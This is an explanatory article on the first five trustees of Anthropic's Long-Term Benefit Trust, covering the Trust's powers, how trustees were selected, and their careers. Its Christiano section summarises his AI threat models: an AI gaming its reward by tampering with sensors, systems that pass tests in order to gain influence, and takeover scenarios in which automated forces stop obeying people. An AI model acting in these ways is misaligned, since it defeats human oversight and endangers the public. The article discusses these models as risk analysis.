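# The founding trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Christiano and Matheny

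## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and how were its first five trustees chosen?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a separate body with five seats that elects most of Anthropic's board of directors. Its trustees hold no stake in the company and do not sit on the board.

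In September 2023 Anthropic named the first five trustees: Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny. Shah and Bahl ran charities that work on health in poor countries. Robinson ran an organisation at the centre of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. Christiano was an AI safety researcher, and Matheny headed RAND, a research institute that has advised the American government on defence since the 1940s. None of the five ran a commercial business.

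### What a trustee can and cannot do

Shareholders normally control a company by electing its board of directors, which chooses the chief executive, who runs the staff. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round, it changed its charter to give the Trust some of that control. The new charter created a class of shares for the Trust alone, called Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, Class T stock has no economic rights and no general vote on other stockholder matters.

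The number of directors the trustees could choose rose in steps. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explained that the trustees would begin with one seat out of five and move to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money. TIME saw the incorporation documents in 2024 and reported that Anthropic had already raised enough for the trustees to gain the second seat that July and the third in November. The trustees took longer to fill the seats, and their appointees became a majority only later, when Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the Trust could fill four of them.

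Trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain large decisions. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gave two examples from the charter: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the notice period for a sale of half or more of the voting power is five calendar days.

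It is less clear whether the trustees can stop such a decision. Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal wrote in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) that the Trust can block important decisions, but Anthropic and its lawyers have described only a right to notice. loops offered a reading that would fit both accounts, in which notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they have elected, so any block would come from the board. That seems the likelier meaning, but it is hard to be sure because the agreement that governs the Trust was still private in early October 2026 and could contain a stronger right.

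The trustees' remaining power is to advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, above all those that concern the risks of AI and its effects on society. The company has committed to seek their advice in one case, when it changes its responsible scaling policy. That policy commits it to adopt stated safeguards before its models pass stated levels of dangerous capability. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy, according to the company statement in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This requirement does not give the Trust a veto. The trustees need information to give useful advice, and on paper their access to it is fairly good. Morley and colleagues described a broad power to request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, though the company may refuse a request, for instance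 to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it had extreme events in mind. It said the Trust could, for example, make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to guard them against theft by a hostile state, even if that meant not being first to market. It did not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Trustees cannot run the company, so they do not set prices, hire researchers or decide when a model goes on sale.

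Trustees also cannot give orders to the directors they elect. Those directors owe stockholders the same legal duties as the rest of the board, as Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME. He had reason to stress this. In November 2023, two months after Anthropic named its trustees, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later under pressure from investors and staff. Over the weekend after the dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. But a director who is unlikely to do anything so drastic is also less useful to a trustee who thinks drastic action is necessary.

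A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

### Why the company wanted outsiders

Anthropic's case for the Trust starts from the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that a deal between two parties brings to a third party who never agreed to it. A factory's neighbours breathe its smoke, and a failing bank can harm people who never had an account there. Externalities can also be good, as when an educated population benefits everyone in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm its conduct does them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so has nothing to bargain with.

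Anthropic argued that the larger these outside effects are, the worse ordinary corporate governance serves the people who bear them. It thought AI might produce larger ones than any earlier technology. The effects it listed included national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, but also enormous gains in health and safety. The laws and customs that restrain other hazardous industries had not yet caught up with AI.

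Ordinary governance does little to fill that gap, because it makes directors answer to stockholders. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic had already loosened this tie by becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. But the public has no obvious way to enforce this duty. Israel, who called the legal form "a flexibility, not a mandate", told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue.

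The Trust changes who can dismiss the directors. A majority of the board is now chosen by people who gain nothing when the share price rises, and the company hoped this would make directors less swayed by the share price when the stakes were highest. For this to work, the trustees must have no financial stake in the company, and ideally their careers should not depend on the AI industry either. These criteria don't favor any profession, so a retired judge or a former central banker would meet them as well as the head of a health charity.

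### From a committee on paper to five names

The idea is about as old as the company. Anthropic included an earlier version, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in the investment documents for its Series A, its first large funding round, in 2021, so its early investors could see some version of the arrangement when they bought in. The round raised $124 million, according to the EA Forum, and its lead investor was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk.

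The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and Anthropic used the two years before then to rework the legal structure and consider candidates. John Morley of Yale Law School and lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini helped to design the new structure and then looked for weaknesses in it, as did Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors. The result was a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Most trusts benefit particular people, but a purpose trust pursues an aim, in this case the same one as the company's, which is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". That wording came after the committee was set up. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the 2021 charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

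The search for trustees took a year and included interviews. Anthropic said it wanted thoughtful people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks, benefits, likely course and effects on society. The personal qualities are vague and hard to check from outside, but a deep understanding of AI is a demanding requirement that should leave some evidence in what a person has written or said. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say how many candidates it had considered or why each of the five met the criteria.

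Anthropic described the trustees as having backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. TIME listed the same fields except public policy, and reported that the co-founders thought these three areas were important to the company's mission. "Social enterprise" is the loosest of these terms. It usually means an organisation that pursues a social aim with business methods, but it can cover most well-run charities. Anthropic gave a fuller reason for this breadth later, when it announced the appointment of the national security expert Richard Fontaine. It said that AI would reshape much more than technology or business, and listed global health as its first example.

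Accounts differ on who chose the first five trustees. According to Anthropic, its board did, while TIME reported that the company's executives did. Morley and colleagues wrote only that the company chose them. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Dario and Daniela Amodei were both executives and directors. In every account, the people the Trust was to oversee selected its first members. There were no sitting trustees, so someone else had to choose. The choice of the founding five therefore shows more about what Anthropic's leaders wanted in an overseer than the choice of later trustees does.

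### Terms and pay

Unlike the first five, later trustees are elected by the sitting trustees, who must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Each term lasts one year. Morley and colleagues explained that terms are short so that trustees' peers have to reassess them often. Short terms also make it easy for a trustee to leave quietly or for colleagues to let one go, and an outsider would have trouble telling which had happened. Trustees can serve successive terms, so short terms do not force a quick turnover.

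The trustees are paid only for their time and service. They hold no equity and take no share of profits, as Anthropic repeated in July 2026 when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust. The company did not say how much trustees are paid. The ban on equity and profit shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't address subtler ones, such as friendship with the founders or a shared outlook. In 2023, the shared outlook that drew attention was effective altruism.

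### The movement behind several of the names

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and then act on the answer. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford and the United States. Its two best-known causes are improving global health, where a small sum can save a life, and reducing the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

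Much of the movement takes its method from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Two former hedge fund analysts started it in 2007 to estimate what charities achieve for each dollar, and it directs donors' money to the few that do best by that measure. Most of these charities run health programmes in poor countries, such as distributing mosquito nets.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large funder that grew out of GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds both global health programmes and AI safety research. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's Series A.

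Anthropic did not say which trustee represented which field, but most can be matched by the posts they held. Christiano fits AI safety and Matheny fits national security and public policy, which leaves social enterprise for the other three. Christiano and Matheny were the first to leave. Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work and Christiano left for a government post in AI safety, according to Anthropic's company page, which Stein-Perlman quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Shah was still chair in October, when Kahn (2026) listed the members in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

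| Trustee | Post in September 2023 | Field | Time on the Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Global health | 2023 to the present |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive and president, Evidence Action | Global health and development | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 to January 2026 |
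| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | AI safety | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | National security and public policy | 2023 to December 2023 |

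## What did Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny bring, and what have they said about AI risk?

Of the founding trustees, Christiano and Matheny had the most obvious qualifications for overseeing an AI company. Christiano had helped develop the method that companies use to train chatbots, and Matheny had spent about twenty years working on technologies that could kill very large numbers of people. Before Anthropic named them as trustees, both had given numerical estimates of the dangers that worried them.

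### Christiano and the training of chatbots

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. His best-known work there was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns from their choices.

In the method's first stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like. In the second stage, the original model produces many new answers, and training pushes it towards those that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, as long as people can recognise a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017)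 was an early demonstration of the method, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of Christiano's co-authors on it.

Christiano has been concerned ever since with a weakness of RLHF, which is that it rewards answers that look good to people. As a model becomes more capable, it may find it easier to produce answers that look good than answers that are good. He has given the example of an AI whose reward depends on what a set of cameras shows. It could earn that reward by improving the world or by tampering with the cameras, and tampering leaves it far more freedom.

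He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on the theory of this problem. Its best-known report, which he wrote with Mark Xu, is on "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to train a model to tell people what it knows even when they could not check the answer themselves. In the camera example, a model trained this way would report that someone had tampered with the picture.

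### The evaluation team and his independence

ARC also had a team, then called ARC Evals, that tested companies' models for dangerous capabilities. *Paul Christiano*, an unsigned profile from Prometheus Root, notes that the team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. The team had also tested Anthropic's models, and it later became a separate organisation, METR.

The same team developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published the month Anthropic named its trustees, explained that such a policy should also state when a developer must stop until its protections improve. The team did not expect such voluntary promises to contain the risk by themselves. In *Responsible Scaling Policies*, the forum user elifland (2023) credited ARC Evals with the proposal and Anthropic with putting a version into practice.

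By the time Christiano joined the Trust, staff at the organisation he founded had tested Anthropic's models and proposed the kind of safety policy that the company adopted. He had also refined and promoted the idea himself. When the board consulted the Trust about changes to the policy, he would therefore be judging a scheme he had helped to design. This work gave him no stake in Anthropic's profits, which the Trust's rules forbid. Someone who wants a scheme to succeed may be slow to admit that it is failing, but he is also more likely than an outsider to notice when a company has quietly weakened it. Because the Trust has so few formal powers, that knowledge may have outweighed his lack of independence from the policy.

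### Two ways to lose control slowly

In 2019 Christiano wrote an essay on what the world might look like if people failed to solve alignment. He thought the usual picture, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. He described two slower failures that could interact.

The first comes from measurement. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages on him and keep whichever works, because you can observe the result. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded. Machine learning is very good at tasks with results that can be measured quickly, and Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what we can achieve on those tasks and on the others. For instance, companies would pursue profit as a stand-in for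 value to their customers, and as they got better at optimising profit, they would end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

People would notice some of this and patch it. But the patches would also need measurable targets, and the system would eventually become too complicated for people to correct by reasoning about it. Christiano thought there might be no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

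The second failure involves systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training tries out huge numbers of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because scoring well gets people to rely on it. Testing for good behaviour may not catch such a system, since passing the test is another way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

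At first these systems would be useful and well behaved. That could change once society depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off the first failures, which would cause others and leave people facing capable systems they could no longer remove. People could also lose control without any visible disaster, if generals gave orders one day and the automated forces ignored them. Some readers took "influence" to mean persuasion and concluded that the story involved no violence. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant.

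Christiano focused on the slow, half-broken world of the first scenario because he thought it contained the last chance to act, though he accepted that it might be brief. There is good reason to expect that it would be. If people still had AI systems they could mostly trust, they would use them to repair the damage, and if they didn't, they would soon lose everything else. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

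### What his probabilities measure

Christiano said on the Bankless podcast that there was perhaps a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI reached human level. He is often quoted as giving those odds, and Fortune (2023) reported the remark in a story about AI taking control of humanity. But takeover accounts for less than half of that figure in the separate estimates he published for several outcomes in April 2023. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces these estimates, in which "powerful AI" means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

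| Outcome | Estimate | How the estimate breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

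The three headline figures can't be added together because the outcomes overlap. A takeover that kills most people counts towards all three. The 46% already includes the other two figures and matches the "50-50" of the podcast. If most people die in 20% of futures and the future is ruined in 46%, then in 26% it is ruined but most people survive. Christiano thought many people might live through a takeover because the AI systems could care about humans a little.

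He warned that these numbers had half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% had much to do with his own research, and he advised people not to defer even to that. All the estimates assumed realistic efforts to prevent disaster. He put the risk of a takeover by systems that humans build at about 50% if no one tried to avoid it.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano guessed that the failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Unlike the takeover estimates he gave two years later, this figure is an average over good and bad outcomes. He said the loss would be close to 100% if he knew that alignment would fail completely. A modest chance of losing nearly everything gives an average in that range, so his guess is reasonably consistent with the later estimates.

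### A trustee reviews Anthropic's policy

In October 2023, about a month after Anthropic named him a trustee, Christiano assessed the company's safeguards in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction and hoped other developers would feel pressure to match it, but thought it was a long way from ideal.

Christiano most liked that the policy was specific. Anthropic had listed test results that would require it to move to "ASL-3", its name for a stricter set of safeguards, and he thought it well over 90% likely that these tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. The company also had to define the next level, ASL-4, and get board approval for the definition before it trained models beyond ASL-3. But the tests were very rough, and there were no audits that would let outsiders trust the company's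 security.

He also wanted better oversight of changes to the policy. Anthropic could amend it by getting the board's approval and publishing the new version. He considered this much better than nothing, but thought effective independent oversight would be better still. He was a trustee when he wrote this, and the board already had to consult the Trust before making such changes, so he does not seem to have regarded consultation as enough.

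Christiano's support for these policies was conditional. He thought a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, but that a private company imposing even a 1% risk of extinction could hardly call itself responsible. He also wanted governments to regulate, and said he would have had serious reservations about voluntary policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He thought a long, global and enforced pause on the most advanced AI, including the production of some computer hardware, would reduce the risk further, but doubted that governments would agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger.

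One reader found the tenfold figure wild, arguing that if aligning AI is extremely hard, a few years' delay will not help much, and even a strong international treaty might only lower the chance of catastrophe from about 60% to 50%. Christiano answered that a very good policy would force a much longer pause in that case, and that he had been assuming international regulation all along. His reply makes the estimate more believable, but it also means that Anthropic could never have delivered the tenfold reduction alone.

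### Matheny's route from vaccines to national security

Matheny came to AI risk through public health, so he has more in common with Shah and Bahl than his job at RAND suggests. As a student in Chicago, he read in a World Bank report that about 2.5 million people a year, most of them children, were dying of diseases that vaccines could prevent. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), this helped turn him from architecture to public health. He earned a master's degree in the field and later a doctorate in applied economics, both at Johns Hopkins University.

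Matheny was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had built the polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades helping to eradicate smallpox, and it now looked possible for someone to recreate it. He wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had warned about biotechnology, and Marshall invited him to Washington. Matheny then studied pandemics and biological weapons at the Center for Biosecurity, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*.

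He then joined IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, to work on detecting biological weapons. He oversaw a forecasting experiment there in which tens of thousands of ordinary people tried to predict world events, and he became the agency's director in 2015. By then he was also concerned about AI. According to *A National Security Insider Does the Math on the Dangers of AI*, a press profile reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he pushed the agency to pay more attention to badly designed AI as well as to biological weapons.

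Congress appointed Matheny to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He also founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a think tank that studies the security risks of AI and other new technologies. According to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), a biography on a Senate committee's website, he went to the White House in 2021 to lead policy on technology and national security, and took over at RAND in July 2022. Through this work he probably came to know many of the officials likely to regulate Anthropic.

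### The price of a year of life

Matheny explained most clearly why he worries about extinction in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), a paper he published while still a health economist. The paper applied the standard tool of health economics, the cost of saving one year of human life, to defending the Earth against asteroids.

He assumed a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid would wipe out humanity in the next century, and that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would halve that chance, lowering it by one in two million. If 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, extinction would destroy 16 million billion years of life. One two-millionth of that is 8 billion years, so the system would cost $2.50 for each year of life saved. Health services in rich countries routinely pay tens of thousands of dollars to save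 a year of life.

Nearly all of the estimated benefit goes to people who do not exist yet. If we count only 10 billion living people with 40 years left each, the same system saves 200,000 years of life in expectation, at $100,000 per year of life, which is 40,000 times the $2.50 estimate. Anyone who thinks we owe little to people who might never be born, or who discounts benefits in the far future as economists usually do, will reject the $2.50 figure. The asteroid figures are also open to revision. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* built directly on Matheny's estimate and sorted asteroids by size, since larger ones generally do more damage.

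The paper's reasoning applies to any danger that could end humanity, including AI. It also explains a remark Matheny made when he took over at RAND, that he hoped to be remembered for reducing the risk of human extinction by 0.00000001 percent or more. On his 2007 assumptions, even that small a reduction would be worth 1.6 million years of life.

In his first years at RAND, Matheny argued publicly that some technologies had advanced faster than our defences and our ways of governing them. For example, he said someone could make a new virus for $100,000, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion. But he was also hopeful. A friend called him an "apocaloptimist", someone who expects a very good future if humanity can avoid destroying itself first. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, he similarly described the possible benefits as phenomenal if people could put up guardrails.

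### Why they left

Matheny resigned in December 2023, three months after Anthropic announced his appointment. The company named no RAND project that might have caused a conflict of interest, but RAND advises the American government on AI, and Matheny, its head, was helping to choose the directors of a company that the government might regulate.

That month Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report on them to the government. Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. This looked bad partly because Open Philanthropy's main donor had also invested in Anthropic.

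The grants alone do not show that the money bought the policy. RAND exists to advise on such orders, and ChinaTalk put RAND's annual revenue at over $350 million, so the grants were about 4% of that. Matheny had also been writing about human extinction for a decade and a half before the grants, and Open Philanthropy may well have paid RAND because he already cared about its causes. But a trustee's independence has to be clear to people who do not know his history, and by December Matheny's was hard to demonstrate.

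Christiano told TIME by email that he had resigned from the trust before taking a job in April 2024 at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute was set up partly to carry out duties that Biden's order had given to the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his role as head of AI safety was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, above all for capabilities that matter to national security. He could not credibly have tested Anthropic's models while helping to choose its directors.

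### Where they are now

Matheny has stayed where he was. RAND's *Leadership* page still listed him as president and chief executive in July 2026.

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. It also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. In a statement on the appointment, he said that AI had advanced very rapidly over the past year and that alignment remained a difficult technical problem. He is still a senior technical adviser at the government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. To hold both posts, he has had to recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including the kind of testing he left the Trust to do.

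## What did Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson bring, and what have they said about AI risk?

Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson were the Trust's only members from April 2024, when Christiano left, until the middle of 2025. All three ran charities, and none specialised in AI or national security. Shah and Bahl knew how to get medicines and health programmes to poor people cheaply. Robinson had helped a large funder decide where to give its money, and was rebuilding the effective altruism movement's central organisation after a scandal.

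Robinson has explained in some detail how he came to take AI risk seriously. It is harder to tell what Shah and Bahl think about it.

### Shah and the cost of saving a life

Shah, who goes by Buddy, trained as a physician and development economist. According to IDinsight's *Neil Buddy Shah*, he co-founded and ran IDinsight, a firm that gathers and analyses evidence for governments and charities in poor countries, and later became managing director of GiveWell. In April 2022 the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2022), or CHAI, named him its next chief executive. Kahn reported that he still had that job in October 2026. He is also vice chair of the Prevail Fund, which designs and runs philanthropic projects worth more than $1 billion, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Neil Buddy Shah*.

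Much of his work has been about finding where help will do the most good. In a February 2024 interview with World of DaaS, a podcast about data, he gave the example of a charity in northern India that persuades parents to send their daughters back to school. Half of the girls who had dropped out lived in about a tenth of the villages, but government records didn't show which ones. Shah and his colleagues trained a fairly basic machine learning model on the areas the charity already knew and used it to predict where the other girls were. The charity could then re-enrol twice as many girls with the same budget.

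He had seen larger differences in malaria prevention. He said the same investment could save eight times as many lives in Guinea as in Chad, and that GiveWell's research had found a dollar could save ten times as many lives in some districts of Uganda as in others.

CHAI played a large part in making HIV drugs affordable. The first effective drugs initially cost about $10,000 per patient per year, and more than 90% of the people dying lived in places that could not afford them. The manufacturers wanted to recover their research costs and protect their high prices in rich countries. CHAI and others brought together large buyers, including governments and the World Bank, and guaranteed the manufacturers hundreds of millions of dollars in annual sales if they cut the price to near the cost of production. Patent agreements and shipment tracking kept the cheap drugs out of rich markets. The price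 fell below $1,000 fairly quickly, and twenty years later it was below $50. Shah also credited President George W. Bush's HIV programme and activists in the affected countries.

People in global health call this method market shaping. It deals with companies whose most profitable work isn't what people need most, which is close to the problem Anthropic set up the Trust to address. But CHAI solved it by offering the companies money, and the trustees have none to offer Anthropic. Shah's experience improving institutions he can't command may carry over better, since CHAI works at the invitation of a health minister or head of state and rarely treats patients itself.

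### What Shah said about AI and future generations

Shah had been a trustee for about five months when the interview came out. He and the host, Auren Hoffman, discussed AI in medicine. Many poor countries have very few doctors. Shah thought it plausible that within five or ten years AI could help community health workers, some with only a high school education, do the work of a primary care doctor. He thought the technology would be easier to get than regulatory approval, public acceptance and money. He also hoped health workers could use AI to detect cervical cancer from photographs and tuberculosis from cheap X-rays. Companies might neglect these uses because the diseases are rarer in rich countries, so he wanted funders to create a market for these tools, much as they had for HIV drugs.

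Neither man mentioned Anthropic or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. This is weak evidence about Shah's views, because Hoffman chose the questions and most of them were about health and data.

In World of DaaS's *Neil Buddy Shah, Clinton Health CEO* (2024), the conversation came closest to AI risk when Hoffman said effective altruism had lost him once it turned to people who might live 100,000 years from now. Shah, whom the episode introduced as a longtime member of the movement, defended part of the idea. He accepted that most people who ever live will probably live in the future and that they matter morally, though he was still deciding how much. He had been very sceptical that anyone alive today could do much for them, but had come to see some ways to start. He wanted to begin with the steps most likely to help, and said his own career was about people living now.

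This answer doesn't establish Shah's view of AI risk, because someone who doesn't care about the year 10,000 can still worry about AI if they expect it to threaten people within a few decades. Shah did not say whether he expected that.

He was more critical of how the movement argues. He agreed with its principle of caring about all people roughly equally, but thought its members relied too heavily on reason and data, when most people change their minds through friends and people they trust. He also agreed with Hoffman that an expert in one field can do harm by acting as an expert in another. That concern could apply to his own role as a doctor overseeing an AI company, although Christiano was still a fellow trustee at the time.

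### Shah's remarks as chair

Since then, Shah has commented on AI in Anthropic's announcements of new trustees and directors. When Richard Fontaine joined the Trust, Shah said that Fontaine's national security experience would help guide the company through the challenges of increasingly powerful AI. When the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Shah said that AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition", that it was reshaping economies and the balance of power between countries, and that governments were adopting it quickly.

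Shah described his own job most clearly when Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board. He said the Trust's role was to appoint directors who would make sure Anthropic responsibly balanced its commitments to stockholders and to the public as it grew. He praised Narasimhan for a career spent bringing scientific breakthroughs into use responsibly.

These remarks suggest that he sees AI as a matter of international security as well as health. But he made them to welcome particular people, and he stressed what each of them knew about, which was security for a national security expert and science for a drug company's chief executive. Shah took no substantive position on catastrophic risk from AI in these announcements or the interview. He did not say how likely he thinks an AI takeover is, how it might happen or what Anthropic should do if its models became too dangerous to release.

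### Bahl and the programme that stopped working

Bahl worked at CHAI long before Shah ran it. According to Evidence Action's *Kanika Bahl*, she set up CHAI's operations in 17 African countries and led a $400 million project to get new HIV drugs and tests to people in 33 countries. She then moved to the nonprofit Results for Development, where she started a team that did similar work on other products, including treatments for childhood pneumonia and bed nets against malaria. She has been on Evidence Action's board since 2015 and is its chief executive and president.

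Evidence Action takes cheap programmes that have done well in trials and runs them for far more people. A programme can fail at this stage even if the original trial was sound, as Evidence Action's No Lean Season did. It helped poor families in northern Bangladesh through the months before the rice harvest, when there is little farm work. Someone from the family could often find work in a city, but many families could not risk the bus fare on a trip that might earn nothing.

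The economists Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak had tested a simple remedy, offering families about $8.50, roughly the cost of the journey, if someone left to look for work. The offer raised the share of families that sent a migrant by about 22 percentage points, and consumption at home rose too. Many families sent someone again in later years without being paid, which suggested that the first trip had taught them migrating was worthwhile.

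Evidence Action built a programme of small travel loans on this result and tested it again on a much larger scale in 2017. This time the loans did not measurably increase migration, and family incomes and consumption did not rise either. This may be because the staff who handed out the loans favoured families that would have sent someone anyway. Evidence Action stopped seeking new money for the programme in 2018 and closed it in 2019, partly because of the disappointing results. It had also ended its relationship with the local organisation that delivered the loans, and it thought its staff and money could do more good elsewhere.

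Few charities publish a result like this about a programme they have promoted to donors, and fewer close the programme. This is good evidence that Bahl can lead an organisation through admitting it was wrong, which would be valuable in someone overseeing a company sure of its own good intentions. However, Evidence Action learned from a trial that the loans weren't working. Nobody can run a trial on whether Anthropic's next model will cause a catastrophe, so a trustee may have to act on much weaker evidence.

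Bahl's work in global health is not a good guide to her views on AI risk, because many people in that field worry about it a great deal and many others think it is a distraction.

### Robinson and the aftermath of FTX

Robinson grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, and became a vegetarian at 11 because the treatment of animals troubled him. He wrote in *Zachary Robinson*, a profile on effective altruism's main website, that he started out as a management consultant at Bain but had little interest in helping rich companies make millions more. After working at a start-up, he took a research job at Open Philanthropy, though he knew nothing about global health. He helped it choose new areas to fund, such as air pollution in South Asia, and as chief of staff he led teams that directed hundreds of millions of dollars in grants.

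He left to deal with serious problems at Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one American and one British, that served as the legal home of many of effective altruism's best-known projects. The problems came from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and later went to prison for fraud.

The two charities had never had chief executives. *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF* explained that the head of each project reported directly to their boards. This left no one to handle legal and financial trouble that affected a charity as a whole, so the American one made Robinson its interim chief executive. He held that job when Anthropic named him a trustee, so of the three, he had the most recent experience of what happens when an organisation depends on a donor or founder who turns out to be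 untrustworthy.

In December 2023 the boards of both charities chose him to lead one of their largest projects, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum and supports its local groups. The centre's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023) reported that the search committee considered hundreds of people. Robinson took no part in the decision. He started in February 2024, according to the centre's *Zachary Robinson*, and the movement's website still named him as chief executive in November 2026.

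Fewer people took part in the Centre's programmes in 2023 and 2024. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report written with his chief of staff, Robinson described the movement's decline after FTX as a possible threat to its existence. The number of participants grew by 20–25% in 2025, and the Centre's staff grew from 42 to 66. The Centre was still part of Effective Ventures because the separation had taken longer than planned.

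### "Principles-first" and the place of AI

Robinson's first major decision at the Centre was to keep it "principles-first", which he announced in a forum post in August 2024. The Centre would promote a way of thinking about how to help others and leave people to choose their own cause. In recent years much of the movement's attention had shifted from global health to AI, and the board had been open to a change of direction.

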